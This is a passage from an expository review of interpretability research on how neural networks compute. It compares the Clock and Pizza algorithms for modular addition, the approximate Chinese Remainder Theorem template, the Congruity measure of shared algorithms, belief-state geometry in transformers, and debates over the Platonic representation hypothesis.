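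The network's input doesn't indicate that 3 comes after 2. Each number is a symbol with its own list of learned values, called its *embedding*. Training often arranges the numbers in circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle θ_a = 360° × ka/n, so its coordinates are (cos θ_a, sin θ_a). With n = 12, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart when k = 1, as on a clock, and 150 degrees apart when k = 5. Most networks use several circles with different frequencies.

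### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the two main candidates. The *Clock* adds the two angles, using the trigonometric identities

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

It then gives each answer c the logit cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is correct. For a = 1, b = 3 and n = 12, the angles are 30 and 90 degrees. The identities give the point (−0.5, 0.866), which is at 120 degrees on the circle, the position of the number 4.

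The *Pizza* takes the mean of the two embeddings. In the same example, the mean of (0.866, 0.5) and (0, 1) is (0.433, 0.75), a point inside the circle. It lies in the direction of 60 degrees at a distance of 0.866 from the centre. The direction is half of the angle we want, so the network still has to double it. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values can do this approximately. If the mean is (x, y), the network computes

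u = |x| − |y|, v = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

Here u is −0.317 and v is 0.612, which gives an angle of about 117 degrees. The nearest number is again 4. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this step.

The Pizza's logit for c is approximately |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c). The first factor is the length of the mean vector, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The table shows this for five pairs whose correct answer is 4.

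| a, b | Clock's point | Pizza's mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 120°, length 1 | 60°, length 1 |
| 1, 3 | 120°, length 1 | 60°, length 0.866 |
| 0, 4 | 120°, length 1 | 60°, length 0.5 |
| 6, 10 | 120°, length 1 | 240°, length 0.5 |
| 11, 5 | 120°, length 1 | Length 0, no direction |

The fourth mean vector, at 240 degrees, points the opposite way from the first three, but doubling its angle gives 480 degrees, which is the same direction as 120. In the last row, the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle and their mean is the centre, so the Pizza algorithm cannot compute the sum from this circle alone. A network can also use other circles, on which the two numbers are not opposite each other.

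The algorithms also need different operations. The Clock multiplies a value from input a by a value from input b. Attention can do this because one input can determine how strongly the network passes on information from the other. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, and two units can compute an absolute value, as r and s do in the difference network.

### Measurements that should separate them

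An interchange intervention that records only the network's answers could easily miss the difference between the Clock and the Pizza. If we take (1, 3) as the base and (0, 4) as the source and replace the base's combined state with the source's, both algorithms still answer 4. However, the logit of the correct answer falls from 0.866 to 0.5 under the Pizza, while it stays the same under the Clock.

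Zhong and colleagues measure this contrast with *distance irrelevance*. They take the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza, and closer to 1 if the difference matters little.

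Their other measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares the directions in which a small change to each embedding would most increase a logit. The Pizza uses only the mean of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the measure is 1. Under the Clock, the direction that most increases the logit of 4 in our example is 30 degrees for the first embedding and 90 degrees for the second, so their cosine similarity is cos 60° = 0.5. An ideal Clock would average 0 over all inputs.

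We can also look at the network's state just after it combines the inputs. The Clock would put every pair of inputs on the edge of a circle, while the Pizza would spread the pairs over the whole disc.

### From one algorithm to two

The Clock was the first of these algorithms reported in a trained network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but only started to get the others right after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

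Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network relied on five frequencies. The Clock's formula, summed over these five, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They could read cos(θ_a + θ_b) and sin(θ_a + θ_b) from the units in the layer after attention. They attributed the calculation to attention and that layer together, so their result holds even if attention does not finish the multiplication by itself.

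*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) then proposed one algorithm for a much wider family of tasks. A mathematical *group* is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as turns of a wheel or reorderings of a list. One can assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for operations a and b, multiplies them, and gives the highest logit to the c whose matrix matches the product. For turns of a wheel, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the Clock.

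Their main example was a network that combines reorderings of five items, of which there are 120. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Keeping only this part of the logits reduced the error on test questions by 70%. They found the same general algorithm across architectures and groups, but the matrices a network used depended on its random starting weights. They therefore took their results to support a weak form of the universality hypothesis, in which networks share principles but not exact circuits.

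Zhong and colleagues challenged the idea that networks learn only one algorithm for modular addition. They compared a transformer with learned attention to one whose attention was fixed to weight the two inputs equally. Both transformers learned to add modulo 59.

| Measure | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
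| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They concluded that the fixed-attention network used the Pizza and the learned-attention network used the Clock. When they kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock's about 75%. A researcher who tested only the Clock might have thought 75% was a fairly good fit. The learned-attention network is closer to the Clock than to the Pizza, but its gradient symmetricity is 33%, well above the ideal Clock's 0.

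Next they trained many transformers with different mixtures of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention increased, the networks' scores switched rather sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share of learned attention. Some networks seemed to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. So the algorithm seems to depend on the architecture, even though all the networks gave the right answers.

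The comparison covered only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which were 34% of the successful one-layer transformers and at most 12% of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by its pattern of logits rather than by a particular circuit. A low distance irrelevance therefore shows that a network's output looks like the Pizza's, but not how the network produced it.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, raised a separate problem for the general group algorithm. They found that networks trained to combine reorderings use circuits based on *cosets*. For example, the 24 reorderings of four items fall into four cosets of six, according to where the last item ends up. A network can find the answer by identifying several cosets that contain it and taking their overlap, without multiplying matrices. In *Uncovering a Universal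 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that Stander and colleagues trained their networks under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, and regard the result as refuting the claim of a universal algorithm.

### A template that covers both

In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues proposed that all these networks follow the same abstract template, based on the *Chinese Remainder Theorem*. This theorem lets us identify a number modulo 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 91 = 7 × 13 and these factors have no common divisor greater than 1. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, while the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these lists is called a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 that is on both.

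The theorem applies only when the modulus splits into suitable factors, and 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers to which a unit responds similarly but not identically. For example, suppose a unit's response to a is cos(360° × 11a/n). If n is 66, the response depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6, so it is the same for 0, 6, 12 and so on. If n is 67, the responses to 0, 6 and 12 are 1, 0.996 and 0.982, so these numbers no longer belong to an exact coset, but the unit still responds to them almost equally.

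A network can still find the right answer by combining several frequencies. With n = 67, frequency 11 alone gives a score of 1 to the correct answer and 0.996 to an answer that is 6 too high. Adding frequency 1 raises these scores to 2 and 1.84. No wrong answer scores higher than 1.84, so the second frequency increases the gap between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.004 to about 0.16.

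The template is called the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*. The network uses a few frequencies, and the units of each frequency pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer. The network then adds up the units' outputs. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza can be different circuits that follow the same template.

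They also derived how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network has m frequencies chosen at random, with equal strength. The correct logit then exceeds every other logit by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With δ = 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, this becomes m > ln n. For n = 91, that is about 4.5 frequencies. The number needed grows slowly with n, reaching only about 8.5 at n = 5,000. The proof is partly heuristic because it uses an approximation that the authors describe as quite bad in some cases. The frequencies in a trained network also aren't independent. For instance, a network that uses frequency 2 is less likely to use 1 or 4.

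McCracken and colleagues tested the template on transformers and on plain multilayer networks (*multilayer perceptrons*), with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, for n from 3 to 4,999 in the perceptrons and over a somewhat narrower range in the transformers. Replacing the first-layer units with fitted sine waves left accuracy at 100% over a wide range of training settings. For the later layers of transformers, they had to include terms that depend directly on a + b, like those in the Clock.

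They also explained some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had set aside because their embeddings did not look circular. In the examples they examined, the plots had paired axes from different circles. When both axes came from the same frequency, the circle appeared.

Unlike the other architectures, perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding used every available frequency, about n/2 of them. Adding either a learned embedding or a second layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

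### Measuring the first layer again

In December 2025, much the same team went further and argued that networks with learned attention do not naturally form the Clock at all. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the finding that most first-layer units are *simple neurons*. Before applying its fixed rule, such a unit computes

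N(a, b) = cos(θ_a + s) + cos(θ_b + t)

where s and t are constants called phases. This expression adds a part that depends on a to a part that depends on b, and never multiplies them.

If the two phases of every unit are equal, we can rewrite the sum as

N(a, b) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos s − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin s

A whole group of units with the same frequency then carries only the two quantities in brackets, which are the coordinates of the Pizza's mean vector, doubled. They fill a disc when plotted for all inputs. If the phases are independent, the units carry all four quantities cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These preserve both angles separately and form a *torus*, the surface of a ring. Adding the matching coordinates of the torus gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how the phases vary, the disc and the torus are the only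 two possibilities, which rules out the Clock's circle.

They first checked the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance within a group of first-layer units, and the points formed a disc. So the two teams cannot disagree only because they trained different networks.

They then trained four architectures to add modulo 59. One had fixed attention, one had learned attention, and two were perceptrons. The first perceptron added the two embeddings before its first layer, which forces the phases to be equal. The second received the embeddings side by side, so it could treat the inputs differently. The main text reports 703 one-layer networks in total, while the appendices report 703 of each architecture.

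For each unit, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated it most. When the phases are equal, this pair has a = b. The recorded pairs clustered around a = b in both transformers and the adding perceptron, but not in the side-by-side perceptron. The distributions of these pairs in the two transformers were less than 0.04 apart on a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions, while each was at least 0.17 from the side-by-side perceptron's distribution.

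In a second test, they used 100 networks of each kind with one, two or three layers, and counted the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in each layer's pattern. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and one hollow. In the first layer, the transformers and the adding perceptron mostly formed discs, while the side-by-side perceptron formed a torus. Later layers tended towards a circle that represents the answer. The count sometimes gave a disc where they expected a circle, which they attribute to the software's difficulty with small holes.

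These results are strong evidence against the claim that learned attention puts the inputs on the Clock's circle before the next layer. They are compatible with the measurements by Nanda and colleagues, who found the angle sums after that layer had applied its fixed rule, because a disc before the rule can lead to something close to a circle after it.

The two transformers do differ, however. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured gradient symmetricity on every possible input and answer, the distance between fixed and learned attention was 0.78, which they call a very strong difference. Neither of the older measures was always enough to tell which kind of attention a network had. They also report in their appendix that some units in learned-attention networks mix the simple pattern with a term that depends on the sum of the angles, as in the Clock. The claim in their abstract that both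 architectures "implement the same algorithm" therefore fits the first-layer geometry better than the details of the output.

The test of peak activations also assumes that the units are simple neurons, so it cannot rule out the more complicated units. Outside replication would help, because the same two researchers lead both papers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that different architectures can produce different solutions, but it does not discuss the new measurements.

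### Does the shared template predict enough?

The two papers resolve the disagreement in different ways. McCracken and colleagues describe the networks more abstractly, using one template that can cover both the Clock and the Pizza even if they are different circuits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measure the lower level again and find that one of the two supposed circuits is mostly absent. The template could still be right if these measurements are wrong, and the two published networks would still both form discs if the template turned out to be too vague.

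A sufficiently vague template would fit any network that solves the task, but this one excludes some solutions. It excludes memorising the whole addition table, and it excludes the method most people would use, which is to add the numbers and subtract n if the total is n or more. A network that used this method would store the size of the total and would not need periodic units. The trained networks satisfied these restrictions over many training settings.

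However, some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal unit satisfies the theorem. Their definition also allows an approximate coset to include all n numbers. Calling a unit's active range an approximate coset therefore adds nothing once we know that its response is a sine wave.

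The template also doesn't predict whether networks prefer exact cosets when these exist. Networks that added modulo 66 did prefer them, which McCracken and colleagues count as strong evidence for the template. The 100,000 networks that added modulo 91 showed no clear preference for any frequency, which they count as evidence that networks learn the same thing whether or not the modulus is prime. Neither result tests the template much, because it is compatible with both.

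The prediction about the number of frequencies is better because a network could fail it. But the theorem shows only that about ln n frequencies are enough, so the perceptrons that used n/2 are consistent with it. Predicting which networks will use only a few requires knowing their architecture, and the link between architecture and the number of frequencies has been observed but not yet explained.

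Modular multiplication is a more independent test. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), by Hiroki Furuta and colleagues, reported that networks trained on this task use all frequencies equally, which would count against a template built on a few frequencies. But Nguyen showed that the result depends on the order in which the numbers are listed.

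When n is prime, every number from 1 to n − 1 is a power of some fixed number, modulo n. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and listed the numbers by exponent. In that order, only four frequencies stood out, and 97% of the units in the layer after attention each responded mainly to a single frequency, whereas no unit did in the ordinary order.

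The arithmetic of the task determines the reordering in advance, so it is not an arbitrary alignment map fitted to the network. Choosing a different base for the powers would only relabel the frequencies. In follow-up experiments with ten primes from 59 to 113, Nguyen found four to seven key frequencies, close to the template's ln n, which is between 4 and 5 for these primes. The range of primes is too narrow to establish that the number of key frequencies grows logarithmically. About 80% of the random starts that Nguyen tried with the prime 113 led to the same mechanism, so the rest may work differently.

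The circular account also extends to a model that produces its answer as an image instead of choosing from a list. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that, in the version of the task with one image per number, the model again encodes the numbers as periodic features and combines them through trigonometric identities.

Even where the template holds, it omits facts that the more detailed accounts include. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. The template implies only that one frequency leaves a small margin for error, but the Pizza's formula predicts these failures, because the mean vector almost vanishes when the inputs are nearly opposite.

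## Evidence for structure shared across architectures

Researchers could compare the modular-addition networks because they could write the rival algorithms as formulas. For most of what a language model does, nobody can write one plausible candidate. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore ask, without identifying the algorithm, whether two networks run the same one.

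### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Under Sun and Toneva's *interpretive equivalence*, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In the task with two switches, "count the switches, then subtract twice the excess over one" is equivalent to "add up the inputs, then cancel any surplus twice over". Neither is equivalent to "add the two one-way differences", because the difference network implements that interpretation but not the other two.

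Méloux and colleagues found that one circuit can fit many interpretations, so Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of implementations. They measure the distance between two interpretations by finding, for each implementation of either one, the nearest implementation of the other, and then taking the largest of these gaps. The result still depends on how abstract the interpretations are. If the interpretation is only "reports whether exactly one switch is on", the counting and difference networks both implement it.

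Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, *Congruity*, works with a sample:

1. For each network, make variants by altering components outside the circuit for the task. These components should not affect the behaviour, so the variants should keep the same algorithm.
2. Take two members of the first network's set and one of the second's. Score 1 if the two from the same set have internal activations at least as close as those of the mixed pair, and 0 otherwise.
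3. Do the same with the roles of the two networks reversed.
4. Repeat n times, add up the scores to get s, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the algorithms differ, each network should always be closer to its own variants, so s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If the algorithms are the same, the mixed pair should be closer about half the time, so s is about n and the congruity is about 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a reordering of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two count the numbers to detect duplicates. They built each algorithm into a transformer by hand, then generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high when both networks ran the same algorithm, and it averaged 0.43 within the sorting family and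 0.01 between the sorting and counting families.

The 0.43 is an average over a four-by-four block of comparisons, which seems to include each sorting algorithm's comparison with itself. If those four scores are close to 1, different sorting algorithms average only about 0.24. The measure would then separate algorithms within a family fairly well, while still showing some similarity between them.

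The second test had trained language models complete sentences about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium share a circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, so the method did more than match networks of similar size. But two Pythia models each scored unexpectedly high against one GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

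This agreement with earlier circuit studies is encouraging, but models in one family also share training data, a tokenizer, and most of their design, any of which could make their activations similar. A stronger test would compare two models from the same family that solve a task differently, or two from different families that solve it the same way.

### What the linear comparison assumes

Congruity measures the distance between two networks by fitting a linear map from each network's activations to the other's and recording the errors. Two networks that run the same algorithm would tend to score as different if no linear map could convert between the ways they store its variables. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that representations with complicated shapes may need another measure.

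Their proofs need further assumptions to relate interpretive equivalence to similarity between representations. The error terms stay small only if a linear map can approximately recover the output from each layer, and another can approximately recover each layer from the output. The equality network's first layer fails the second condition because the final answer doesn't determine u₁ to u₄. The bounds are therefore most informative about layers that contain little besides the answer.

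A linear comparison can also overstate similarity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that a sufficiently permissive linear equivalence makes almost any two representations equivalent on a finite sample. GPT-2 Small has 768 activations per position in each layer, so an unrestricted linear fit could match nearly any target exactly on 200 sentences. The large gap between 0.13 and the scores within families suggests that this did not happen here, but the risk grows with model width.

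The scores have no natural threshold either. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its identification of parts of speech and got a score of 0.48, which is higher than the average for the sorting family. Scores were even higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mainly on grammar. These scores are more useful for ranking comparisons than for deciding whether two processes are the same.

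### Predicting structure from the data

Researchers can run a different kind of test when they can derive from theory, in advance, what every good solution must contain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applies such a test to networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequences come from a *hidden Markov model*, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols.

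In one example, the machine repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who starts partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next. The best she can do is give each possibility a probability, and this list of probabilities is her *belief state*. If η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of chances of emitting x and moving from each state to each other state, the belief after seeing x is

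η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Symbols seen | Belief that the next symbol is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

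After either 1, 0 or 0, 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after that is not. Distinguishing the two cases still helps a network trained only to predict the next symbol, because the difference will affect its prediction one step later.

A belief over three hidden states is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

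In Mess3, a linear map can convert beliefs into next-symbol probabilities and back, so the fractal doesn't show that the network stores anything beyond its next prediction. A second process emits two random digits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1 and 0 otherwise. It gives better evidence because many of its 36 beliefs lead to the same next prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers.

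*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the test to three kinds of recurrent network. These carry a state forward from symbol to symbol, whereas a transformer uses all the earlier symbols at once. For each of three processes, a linear map recovered essentially the same arrangement of beliefs in every architecture. For transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, the angles between the recovered beliefs matched the theoretical angles with R² between 0.99 and 1.00. Networks with random weights gave poor fits.

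One of the three processes cannot be described with finitely many ordinary hidden states, but it can be described compactly using the mathematics of quantum theory. The networks matched this compact description much better than they matched an approximation with ordinary hidden states. The result concerns which geometry summarises the past compactly, and is not evidence of quantum effects in the hardware, since these were ordinary networks running on ordinary computers.

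Each of these comparisons fits a separate map to each network. The architectures therefore share an arrangement that a linear map can recover, though their raw activations may stretch it in different ways. The trained networks represent the beliefs linearly, but the task does not require this. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that perfectly solves the task with the third reporting digit without representing the beliefs linearly in its activations.

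### What attention adds to the predicted structure

The update rule is recursive, since each new belief depends on the last one. A recurrent network can follow it step by step. A single attention layer cannot, because it collects a separate contribution from each earlier symbol and adds them up. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating would look like under this constraint:

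constrained belief = starting belief + the sum of each symbol's separate correction

Suppose that the hidden state never changes and that seeing an A raises the belief in one of three states from 0.33 to 0.60. The correct belief after three As is 0.93. Adding the same correction three times gives 1.13, which can't be a probability. The constrained belief, which adds corrections this way, therefore moves in roughly the right direction but doesn't reproduce the correct geometry.

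In Mess3 the hidden state changes over time, so older symbols matter less. If x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, a symbol from n steps back has (1 − 3x)ⁿ times the weight of a current one. With x = 0.15, symbols from one, two and three steps back have relative weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. Piotrowski and colleagues found this decay in the attention weights of a trained one-layer transformer. Just after attention, its activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained formula and differed visibly from the belief fractal. The rest of the layer transformed this fractal into the belief fractal.

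The theory also predicts which cases the architecture will handle poorly. With x = 0.45, the hidden state stays the same only 10% of the time, so evidence for a state one step ago is evidence against it now. The factor becomes −0.35, so the corrections alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. In such cases, a transformer with one attention head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well. Adding a second head, whose contributions pointed in the opposite direction, solved the problem.

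We can now separate what comes from the data and what comes from the architecture.

| Observation in the one-layer transformer | What predicts it | Should a recurrent network share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final activations arrange the sequences by belief | The process that generated the data | Yes, and those tested do |
| Activations just after attention form a different fractal | The data, together with attention's way of adding up contributions | There is no reason to expect it |
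| One head is not enough when x is above 1/3 | The data, together with the rule that attention weights cannot be negative | No, since it can update its state without attention |

Architectures with quite different internal steps arrive at the same final arrangement, which supports a structural explanation. The intermediate fractal depends on how attention works, so it supports a substrate-level explanation. Neither explanation is a rough version of the other. Someone who knew only the belief theory would misread the activations after attention as a failure, and someone who knew only the attention weights would have trouble explaining why those weights decay at exactly that rate.

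The separation is unusually clean because the researchers know the process that produced the data. They can calculate what an ideal predictor would represent and attribute systematic departures from it to the architecture. Still, the constrained formula fitted best when the symbols were moderately informative about the hidden state. Piotrowski and colleagues have no full mathematical account of how the last layer bends the representations, and they note that the details of the correspondence no longer hold when the first layer has many heads.

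### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Belief-state experiments compare networks trained on the same artificial sequences. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that as networks become more capable, even those trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality. This is a strong form of the universality hypothesis because it covers models of images as well as models of text.

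Some of the evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models on captioned photographs. For each photograph, researchers find its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then count how many photograph-caption pairs appear on both lists. This overlap is greater for more capable models. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the inputs at once, also rises with capability.

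Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size alone can raise similarity scores. Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance when the sample is small. Deeper networks get higher scores when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, because there are more pairs to choose from. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600.

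Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, and counting only the part of the real score above what shuffled data usually gave. On 1,024 photographs and 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near which others but not on the distances between them.

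If all the distances between inputs are the same in two networks, each input also has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if one network places three inputs on a line at 0, 1 and 3 and another places them at 0, 1 and 9, the nearest neighbours are the same but the distances differ.

Two other studies from 2026 refined the result but differed on what is shared. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) tested larger sets of inputs and found that the overlap among a fixed number of neighbours collapses. They took this to mean that only coarse structure is shared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) argues that relations among inputs converge both locally and globally, even though distances do not.

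In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement to the measures used. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of a million than in a set of a thousand, so the larger set tests agreement at a finer scale. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed fairly stable. The global relations that You and colleagues measured consisted mostly of nearest-neighbour links, which made up about 88% of the shared connections in the pairs studied.

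Shi and colleagues also question the correction that removed most of the CKA trend. When CKA is taken from the best match among many layers, the score expected by chance rises with the effective number of dimensions, so correcting for it can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is stronger, as long as one states the scale.

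*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that the Platonic claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore. Convergence may be almost automatic on a small sample if we ignore every difference that a linear map can undo, but models of different design can hardly ever count as converged if we ignore only rotations and similar changes.

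*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity scores cannot determine what a state represents when several candidates vary together. If two networks respond alike to every cat and also to every fox seen at dusk, the score is the same whether the state stands for "cat" or for "cat or fox at dusk". We need to know how the network uses the state in a task to tell whether the state misrepresents the fox as a cat or correctly represents "cat or fox at dusk".

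### The same function with different representations

Even complete agreement on outputs does not force networks to share a geometry. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weighted sums but no rule φ between them. A small example shows why. Both of these networks output x₁ + x₂:

Network 1: h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, output = h₁ + h₂

Network 2: h₁ = 10x₁, h₂ = 0.1x₂, output = 0.1h₁ + 10h₂

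The two networks give the same output for every input, but an input can have a different nearest neighbour in each network's middle layer. Among the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first network's middle layer places (0, 0) nearest to (1, 0), at a distance of 1. The second network's middle layer places it nearest to (0, 2), at a distance of 0.2.

A linear map converts one of these middle layers into the other, so a method such as Congruity would treat them as the same. A third network could instead add the inputs in its first layer and keep only the total. Its output would still be correct, but no map could recover x₁ and x₂ from that total.

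When separately trained networks do agree, the explanation must therefore include something besides the function they compute, such as how training selects among solutions. Shi and colleagues prove that in linear autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs. In a second simple model, learners with different training objectives develop the same ordering of distances but not the same distances. Several of these predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions, so the theory is still far from explaining the behaviour of large models.

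*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) reports that Ziyin and Chuang proved in 2025 that certain deep linear networks of different widths and depths can learn the same representation up to a rotation. This positive result is compatible with the negative ones because it concerns what training can produce, while they concern what the function allows.

Riemenschneider and Frank's experiment shows how the task can limit this freedom. They trained one transformer to do modular arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 112 in two artificial "languages" with no number symbols in common. Addition alone cannot determine which symbols correspond. If we double every number in one language, 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 6 + 10 = 16, and every other equation also stays true. There are 12,656 such relabellings, but a second task, choosing the larger of two numbers, rules out all but one.

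With addition alone, the two languages used closely overlapping sets of directions in the network's activations, but the average cosine similarity between corresponding answers was only 0.015 across 20 trained models. With the second task, it was 0.843. A property learned in one language also transferred better to the other when it involved answers that the tasks had determined. Two systems can thus use the same subspace but represent the same answers differently within it, and a measure that detects only the subspace would miss the difference. The experiment compares two languages inside one model, so it can only suggest what happens between separately trained networks.

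### Structure in the data or in the computation

Activations reflect the structure of the inputs as well as what the network does with them, as Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq warned in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). Two networks that see the same inputs may therefore have similar activations without sharing an algorithm. In an extreme case, two networks that only copied their inputs into their first layers, and did nothing useful afterward, would get a perfect score at those layers on every similarity measure.

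*Sparse autoencoders* re-describe a network's activations as sums of a few features drawn from a long learned list, and researchers then try to say what each feature responds to. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also produce readable features from transformers with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still differ from word to word, so a feature that responds to "Mary" need not reflect anything the network has learned to compute. Causal tests have a similar problem, because complex alignment maps also score highly on random networks.

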